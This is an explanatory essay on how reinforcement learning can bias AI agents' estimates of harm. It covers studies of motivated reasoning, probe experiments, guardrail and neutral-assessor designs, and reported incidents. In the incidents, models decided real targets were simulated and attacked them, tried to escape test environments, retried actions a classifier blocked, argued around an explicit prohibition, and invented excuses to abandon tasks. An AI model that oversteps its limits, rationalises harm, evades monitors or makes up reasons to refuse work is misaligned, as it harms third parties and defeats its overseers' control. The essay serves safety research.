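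Even an undivided agent can be misled if its evidence is poor enough. If it receives only a score, the hypotheses "my actions are going well" and "something has corrupted the score" may predict exactly the same numbers. The agent then can't tell which is true, however carefully it updates, unless it gets evidence from another source.

### Rewarding the excuse along with the act

Mythos 5 did not tamper with any of its evidence when it judged that its real targets were simulated, so such a bias needs another explanation. A likely explanation is how developers train language models to complete tasks.

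A model writes some reasoning and then acts. In *reinforcement learning*, the training program scores the result and makes the model more likely to write whatever led to a high score. If the score depends only on the result, this change applies to the reasoning as well as the act, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Suppose an agent faces the same hacking task many times. In 20% of its runs, it writes that the target is simulated and attacks. In 1%, it writes that the target is real and attacks anyway. In the other 79%, it writes that the target might be real and stops. Only attacks earn a reward, and each round of training doubles the weight of the rewarded runs relative to the rest. After five rounds, the shares are as follows:

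| What the agent writes and does | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Simulated", attacks | 20% | 85% |
| "Real", attacks anyway | 1% | 4% |
| "Might be real", stops | 79% | 11% |

The doubling is invented, but any factor above 1 moves the shares in the same direction. The excuse became common because it came before a rewarded act, even though the evidence about the target never changed and the agent never tried to deceive itself.

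The agent's scruples determine which justification spreads. At the start, it made twenty attacks with an excuse for every one without, perhaps because earlier training had discouraged it from knowingly harming people. The ratio was the same at the end. An agent without scruples, like the ruthless shipowner, would not have needed the excuse.

Doubling the weight of rewarded runs is the same calculation as in control as inference, where each possible course of events is weighted by how well it turned out. But the correction is harder to apply to a language model. Levine's algorithm keeps its model of the world separate from its choice of actions, so a designer can freeze one and adjust the other. A language model writes "the target is simulated" in the same way as it writes the command that attacks the target, and training adjusts both. Checking the sentence for accuracy during training might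 not help, because if all the training targets are simulated, the sentence is false only when the agent later meets a real one.

### Training a model against its later instructions

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested how a model reasons when its instructions conflict with what its training rewarded. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, and trained it separately in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they had it advise people choosing between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later, and rewarded it for always recommending the same kind of option.

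Each setting had ten rounds of training, within which the model usually reached the maximum score. For every question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the training program used the best-scoring one as an example to follow and the worst as an example to avoid. At first the model refused to explain how to rob a bank at gunpoint, but after four rounds it was giving step-by-step instructions.

Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models written principles that opposed the training. For instance, they told the model that had learned to comply with harmful requests to consider the risks, and the one that had learned to recommend quick rewards to prefer long-term benefit. Each model followed the principles less the further its training had gone. The models increasingly reinterpreted the principles or played down the harm, rather than ignoring the principles. One model wrote that a racist essay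 would benefit society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

A larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average rating rose steadily over training, and motivated reasoning increased in all five settings. Fully genuine reasoning became less common, closely tracking the fall in obedience to the principles.

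One of the researchers checked the judge by rating 50 responses on the same scale. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, but in one case they were at opposite extremes. When Howe and Carroll reduced the scale to two categories, agreement was 0.80 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but only one person did the checking, and that person was involved in the study. All 50 responses came from the eighth round of one setting, in which a model trained to recommend immediate rewards had instructions to recommend later ones, so it is less clear how well the judge rates reasoning about harm.

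The judge could also have rated reasoning as strained because it led to breaking the principles. It had the principles, and reasoning that leads to breaking them is likely to look strained whatever produced it. The best evidence against this explanation comes from comparing training towards opposite choices. Training towards safe choices produced strained arguments for safety, and training towards risky choices on the same questions produced strained arguments for risk. If the models had just been careless, their mistakes should not have favoured whichever choice was rewarded. The studies of Mythos 5 included no such comparison.

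Another problem is that the instructions in the main experiment came close to prompting the models to rationalise. Except in the setting with harmful requests, Howe and Carroll told the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the principles. They reply that the model could already see the principles when it gave its first answer. More convincingly, they also told models to follow the principles directly. Obedience was better on average, but in most settings it still declined over training, and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once, so it is hard to tell how much of that unevenness is due to chance.

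In both this study and the next one, smaller monitoring models that read the reasoning had difficulty recognising when it was motivated.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, which does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Motivated reasoning can still be faithful, since a chain of thought can accurately record a biased process. This matches the interpretation of the 2026 incidents as cases of biased belief, while unfaithful reasoning is closer to stating a belief without holding it. The experiment doesn't show which of the two it produced, because the only evidence was what the models wrote and recommended.

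### Signs of the answer before the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, examined the models' internal workings instead. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once for each possible answer, with a hint pointing to that answer. The hint was a remark that an expert had chosen the answer, an earlier reply in which the model seemed to have given it, or a hidden label marking it as correct. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they classed its reasoning as motivated.

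The supposed earlier reply changed the most answers, and the hidden label changed the fewest. The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions. Gemma, the smallest model, switched answers more often than the other two.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained *probes*, simple programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would switch. They used only activity from just before the model began to reason, and only cases in which its written reasoning did not mention the hint. When the probes scored one case in which the model would switch and one in which it would not, they scored the first higher 65 to 82% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

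This suggests that a model may be partly committed to an answer before it writes any reasons for it. But the probes may only be detecting that the question is hard for the model, since a model that is unsure of its answer is easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the switch.

They also tested whether probes could identify the hinted answer at different points in the reasoning. In one analysis of Qwen with expert hints, a probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, barely above chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. They think the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could often identify the hinted answer at the end even when the model had rejected it, so their success there does not by itself show that the hint persuaded the model.

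The description of these switches as "motivated" is open to a serious objection, because an expert's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.40 in answer A and 0.20 in each of B, C and D. It learns that an expert chose B. If the expert is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks each wrong answer equally often, the model's credence in B should become

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.7}{0.20 \times 0.7 + 0.40 \times 0.1 + 0.20 \times 0.1 + 0.20 \times 0.1} \approx 0.64$$

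so it ought to switch. If it then defends B without mentioning the expert, it has been less than candid about its reasons, but its answer is reasonable. A label marking an answer as correct is evidence too. The supposed earlier reply is weaker evidence, since the model can work through the question again, and yet it had the greatest effect. Sensible deference therefore probably doesn't explain everything. Even there, the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning after it had seemingly answered, which it could easily take as a request to defend the answer.

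A fairer test would tell the model that the hinted answer was picked at random, since a model that followed hints only as evidence would then ignore them. The experiment also didn't reward the models for giving the hinted answer. It therefore bears on whether a conclusion can come before the reasons for it, but not on whether a reward can select the conclusion, which is the question Howe and Carroll's experiment addresses. Using the same probes on models trained as Howe and Carroll trained theirs could test whether a conclusion selected by reward also comes before the reasons for it.

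### From small models to large ones

All four models in these experiments have about eight billion parameters or fewer, which makes them smaller than the models companies use for their leading agents. Howe and Carroll see no reason why their results should not generalise, but they did not test other model families. They also doubt that a developer would train a model entirely on examples that contradict its later instructions, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples contradicted them.

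Training that rewards results reinforces the text that led to them, whatever the model's size. The amount of bias this produces may depend on the model's ability. A more capable model may find more honest ways to earn the reward, and it may also write excuses that are harder to recognise. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite earlier findings that DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much larger than the models they tested, often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced them. Greater ability evidently does not always prevent motivated reasoning, since Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did.

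The difference in tasks may matter more than the difference in model size. The small models could mostly answer their questions without reasoning at length, so their reasoning didn't need to affect their answers. An agent breaking into a network has to reason well about the network to get the reward, but it doesn't lose the reward if it is wrong about whether the network's owners are real. Training could therefore make an agent's technical reasoning more accurate while still letting its estimates of harm be shaped by what helps it complete the task.

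## Designing AI systems whose estimates of harm do not follow their goals

An agent's estimate of harm can shift to suit its goal when the same training shapes both. One remedy is to have the estimate made by a separate system whose reward does not depend on the answer. Developers can also change the rule the agent follows or what it gains from a convenient estimate. They can train it to reason more fairly, and check its judgment against that of a copy with no task to finish.

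### A predictor with no stake in the answer

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a separate system of this kind, called *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A world model generates theories that could explain a fixed collection of data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. Neither part pursues a goal in the world. Before an agent could run a command, a *guardrail* would get an estimate of the harm and block the command if the estimate was too high.

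Scientist AI's training is meant to keep its estimates honest. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning came before a rewarded act, whereas Scientist AI's training would adjust its estimates only to fit the data, regardless of the estimates' consequences. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this *consequence-invariant* training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor could forecast that its warning would end a hacking exercise, but its training would never have favoured estimates that let exercises continue.

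Their design also separates what people say from what is true. The predictor would record the sentence "this test has no internet access" as something somebody wrote, and estimate separately whether it was true. In the 2026 incidents, the predictor would then have used the false assurance as one piece of evidence among many.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be small because a predictor could cause the harms they consider only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way. They expect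 C to be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern.

The argument does not cover honest, isolated mistakes, and a single one might be enough to lead an agent to publish a malicious package. The argument also depends on a method for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what, and so far Bengio and his colleagues have only listed the requirements for such a method.

LawZero, the organisation where Bengio is scientific director, has a more modest immediate goal. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, it wants to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. The 2025 proposal suggests building one by further training an existing language model, but language models often give incoherent probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that they break even the rule that the probabilities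 of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose a guardrail gives harm a probability of 0.03 and no harm 0.90, and the limit for harm is 0.05. It would permit the act if asked about harm but forbid it if asked about safety, because a 0.90 probability of no harm implies a 0.10 probability of harm.

### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

A coherent predictor that averages over several theories can underestimate a serious danger if most of them predict little harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories about the world, one of which is right, but nobody knows which. Using the highest probability of harm that any theory gives can't underestimate the danger, because that probability is at least as high as the one the right theory gives. But an absurd theory could then block every action by assigning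 it a high probability of harm, so they consider only theories that are plausible on the evidence.

Suppose an agent is about to attack a computer, and the evidence leaves three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The target is simulated | 0.80 | 0 |
| The target is real, and its owner has agreed | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The target is real and has no connection to the exercise | 0.05 | 0.90 |

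The ordinary estimate is the weighted average:

$$0.80 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.06$$

The first cautious method multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts and picks the theory with the largest product. Here it picks the last theory, whose product is 0.045, and uses that theory's prediction of 0.90 as the bound on harm. Bengio and Cohen's group proves that this bound eventually holds if the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source. Observations do not meet that condition if the agent keeps changing its surroundings.

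Their second method does not need it. It ranks the theories from most to least likely, then divides each theory's probability by the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It keeps the theory if the result is at least α. The bound is the highest probability of harm given by any theory it keeps. For the three theories in the table, the results are 1, about 0.16 and 0.05. With α at 0.10, the method drops the last theory and the bound is 0.10. With α at 0.04, it keeps all three and the bound is 0.90.

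To be 95% sure that the true theory always stays in the set, α must be less than 0.05 times the theory's probability before any evidence. If that prior probability was 0.10, α must be below 0.005, so a theory with a probability of just over half a percent could block an action. This makes it harder for an agent to persuade itself that an action is harmless. When researchers questioned Mythos 5, it lowered its estimate of the probability that its target was real from 5% to between 1 and 2%. Under this rule, even the lower estimate would have been high enough for that theory to block the action.

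Such caution can leave an agent with little reward. The same researchers tested their guardrails in a game with ten possible actions, in which any payoff above a set limit causes an explosion and ends the game. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At high values, it usually underestimated the danger of the riskiest actions. The game therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious bound in practice, and the bound's main advantage is its guarantee.

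### Who describes the act

A separate predictor of harm doesn't help much if the agent decides what to ask it. An agent could ask whether it is harmful to "publish a test package" and leave out that the package steals passwords. It could also keep asking until it got a favourable answer, then stop. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem the possibility that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the predictor.

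They have a partial answer to one such loophole, tampering with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, the data cannot show whether the predictor is forecasting actual harm or only *recorded* harm. If it is forecasting recorded harm, an agent could make an act look harmless by planning to falsify the record. But a sufficiently cautious set of theories would keep both possibilities. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

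A more general response is to prevent the agent from choosing which questions the predictor is asked. Ordinary software could send the predictor every proposed command and the results of earlier commands, but not the agent's explanation. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, for example when an agent proposes installing a software patch.

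Anthropic already uses a simpler check of this kind in Claude Code, its programming tool. A classifier examines each proposed action before it runs and can block it. Anthropic tested the classifier on the 2026 incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action, which the classifier also blocked. So a separate check can be effective even against a persistent agent, but it fails if it makes the same mistake about the situation as the agent.

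### Rules that do not depend on the agent's own estimate

A belief-based rule gives an agent a reason to lower its credence in harm. Alternative rules differ in how much of that reason they leave. Suppose an attack would do 200 units of damage if the target company is real and none if it is simulated. The evidence supports a 30% chance that the company is real, but the agent has persuaded itself that the chance is only 1%.

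| Rule | If the agent's credence is 30% | If the agent's credence is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Act if your credence in harm is at most 5% | Forbids | Permits |
| Act if the harm you expect is at most 5 units | Forbids (60 units) | Permits (2 units) |
| Act if a neutral assessor would put harm at 5% or less | Forbids | Forbids |
| Treat the company as real unless there is strong evidence that it isn't | Forbids | Forbids |

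A limit on expected harm requires a lower credence in harm when the possible damage is greater. If the limit is 5 units, an agent that could cause 200 units of damage has to lower its credence to 2.5% before it may act, and one that could cause 20,000 units has to lower it to 0.025%. This is an improvement, but an agent that can persuade itself of anything will still meet the limit.

The neutral assessor is a person or system with the same evidence and no interest in the task. Under this rule, the agent gains nothing by misjudging the evidence it has, but it can still gain by not collecting more. If an owner stops his inspection early, his credence may fit the evidence he has, and a neutral assessor would agree with him. The assessor must therefore be able to ask for more evidence.

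Treating a situation as real by default also makes many bad arguments useless to the agent. A very thorough simulation could explain almost anything the agent sees, so the agent can nearly always argue that the evidence fits one. Under this rule, before treating the situation as simulated, the agent also needs a sign that a real system would almost never give, such as confirmation from the operator through a channel that the agent can't alter.

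The drawback of the rule is that the agent will sometimes refuse to attack a target that really is simulated. Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 hacking tests and accidentally leaves the agent connected to real systems in ten of them. The other 990 are sealed, but only 60% of those contain strong evidence that they are. An agent that follows the rule avoids ten real attacks but unnecessarily abandons 396 sealed tests. This is worthwhile if an attack on a real company is at least 40 times as bad as losing one test, which seems likely.

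Those losses would make tests of hacking ability less informative, because a model that refuses to attack looks less capable than it is. But they would make a model's behaviour in tests a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere, if it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a simulation.

Developers can avoid much of this drawback by listing the systems that the agent may attack, so that it doesn't have to decide whether anything is real. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents included such a list. An agent may still misread the list in its own favour. In a later test by Anthropic, one model facing an explicit prohibition argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

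Another approach changes the agent's initial beliefs instead of its rule. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose sensibly given a mistaken model of the world. Such an agent can remain mistaken because its own actions produce evidence that seems to confirm its model. For example, an agent that believes everyone it meets is a scripted actor will treat their complaints as part of the script. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger rewards and penalties often cannot fix this, and that developers should design an agent's initial beliefs so that it cannot justify unsafe acts. They tested their predictions about flattery, invented facts and deception on six families of language models, but did not test agents that wrongly believe they are in a simulation.

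If developers carried this far enough, an agent would be unable to believe that it was in a simulation even when it was. Its belief would still be inaccurate, but it would be convenient for its developers instead of for itself. Cohen's and Bratman's notion of acceptance offers a better way to get the same caution. An agent can have a credence of 0.95 that its target is simulated and still accept, when deciding what to do, that the target is real. A rule requiring this acceptance would make the agent cautious without making its estimate less accurate.

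### Giving the agent nothing to gain

A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows where the motive for a convenient belief comes from. The state of the hull affects the evidence, which affects the owner's credence in harm. Under a belief-based rule, his credence affects whether he may sail, and that affects his profit. The hull also affects whether the passengers drown, but no arrow runs from his credence back to the hull. So he can raise his expected profit by lowering his credence, without making the ship any safer.

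If a neutral assessor is used, the owner's credence no longer affects whether he is permitted to act, so the diagram has no arrow from one to the other. He could still benefit from misleading the assessor, so designers also need to check the diagram for arrows from his actions to the assessor's evidence.

Alternatively, we could drop the permission and count the passengers' deaths in the owner's objective. His credence then affects the result only by guiding his choice, and an accurate credence guides it best. Everitt and colleagues' remedy for tampering is similar, since the agent gains nothing by adopting a more comforting model of the world.

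Developers could also pay the agent for stopping. Recall the agent that gives harm no weight and avoids a free test because a bad result, which it thinks 4% likely, would cost it an act worth 10. If it also earns 10 for stopping after a bad result, it expects

$$0.96 \times 10 + 0.04 \times 10 = 10$$

with the test and 10 without it, so it has no reason to avoid the truth. The payment has to be exact, though. At 12, the agent would do best to report harm whether or not there was any.

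Models do sometimes stop without a good reason. Anthropic searched its training runs for cases in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 18.6% of the flagged cases, the model invented an excuse to give up. A developer who rewards stopping therefore needs to check that there was a good reason to stop.

Other results suggest that the incentive matters. Anthropic's research model abandoned its task when it could do so without penalty. In a different set of replays, the researchers showed it only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. It never attacked the real targets, but it always looked for simulated ones. It still had a task that it could complete only by finding something to attack.

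The main difficulty with all these designs is that a trained system may not pursue the objective its developers wrote down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Similarly, an agent whose objective counts harm might learn to avoid only what looked like harm in training. Removing the incentive is still worthwhile because training then no longer favours the convenient estimate, but it does not ensure that the agent learns the intended objective.

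### Training against biased reasoning

Developers can also tell a model how to reason and train it to reason that way. In its constitution for Claude, a published description of how it wants its models to think and behave, Anthropic asks them to avoid motivated reasoning towards conclusions that would let them finish a task. It also asks them to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real.

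The 2026 incidents show that such guidance isn't enough by itself. Anthropic had also begun to build training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of alignment, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released that version. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake and doubts that they caused much laziness.

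To measure the effect, Anthropic later resumed training from a point midway through Mythos 5's training, using a broader set of these tasks. Another model scored the reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10 (most biased). The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the additional tasks. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same kind of test. Anthropic had picked scenarios that brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, which may make the newer ones look better by comparison.

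These results fit the idea that rewards for finishing a task encourage excuses, but other results from the same investigation do not. If rewards steadily reinforced excuses along with the acts they excuse, excuses should become more common during training. In Mythos 5, however, the share of training runs that Anthropic flagged for mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end. The search covered only cases in which the model first acknowledged a constraint, so it would have missed cases in which the model had stopped mentioning the constraint. Anthropic also found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

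Training might also change what a model writes without changing what it does. If a grader penalises the excuses it recognises, the model may learn to write different ones. The impossible tasks reduce this risk because they reward the model for stopping, whatever reasons it gives.

Anthropic's measurements of behaviour are mostly encouraging. In simulated tasks that a model could complete only by breaking out of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In the simulated hacking challenge, the two newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to decide that their surroundings were fake. When they did, they were also less likely to do something severely harmful, so their behaviour changed as well as the reasons they gave.

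One result supports the worry, however. Anthropic had several models take over the research model's run at the point where it began attacking its neighbours. Opus 5 continued the attack nearly every time, and when the researchers asked right afterwards whether the reasoning had been biased, it nearly always agreed that it had. Opus 5 was continuing another model's work for only one step, so it might not behave this way in a run of its own. But it could evidently recognise a bias without acting on that recognition.

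### Judging the act from outside the task

A model that can recognise bad reasoning when asked about it could help to detect such reasoning while an agent is working. The developer would show a fresh copy of the agent the same evidence, without the goal or the earlier reasoning, and compare the two judgments. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of Mythos 5 that saw the original's evidence one piece at a time recognised signs of a real system far more often than the original had. Anthropic mentions a similar contrast in Claude Fable 5, which argued itself into fixing prices during a simulated business exercise after describing the practice as unethical.

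It is better to compare how much weight the agent and the copy give each result than to compare their credences, because the agent may have good reasons that the copy lacks. For example, an operator's assurance that the system is simulated can justify a much lower credence that it is real. If a result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the agent and the copy should each multiply their odds that the system is real by four. If the agent's credence doesn't move, the agent has given the result no weight, and this difference from the copy needs an explanation.

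The developer can also ask the agent a conditional question. Anthropic asked its research model 300 times whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it continued its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. Its judgment of what would be wrong in a real system was much better than its judgment of whether the system was real. A developer could therefore take the first judgment from the agent and the second from the copy. If the agent puts the chance of harm in a real system at 0.90, and the copy puts the chance that the system is real at 0.80, the combined estimate is

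$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$$

assuming that an attack on a simulated system does no harm. If the agent's own credence that the system is real were 0.01, using that instead would give an estimate of 0.009, low enough to pass a 1% limit.

The copy needs the original evidence rather than the agent's notes on it. After software first replaced the record of Mythos 5's work with a summary, the model almost stopped acknowledging that it might be doing real harm. After the second summary, it acknowledged this in about 40% of its answers. A summary can preserve a bias or partly remove it, and a developer can't rely on either outcome.

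A copy may also share the agent's faults. Anthropic points out that many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The agent and its copy could then agree and both be wrong. A model from another developer might help, if its training did not create the same tendency.

The comparison won't make an act safer if the agent can ignore it. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 wrote that an attack would harm a real person and still carried it out. The outside judgment must therefore control whether the command runs. When the agent and its copy disagree about an act that could hurt someone, the software can hold the command until a person has looked at the evidence.
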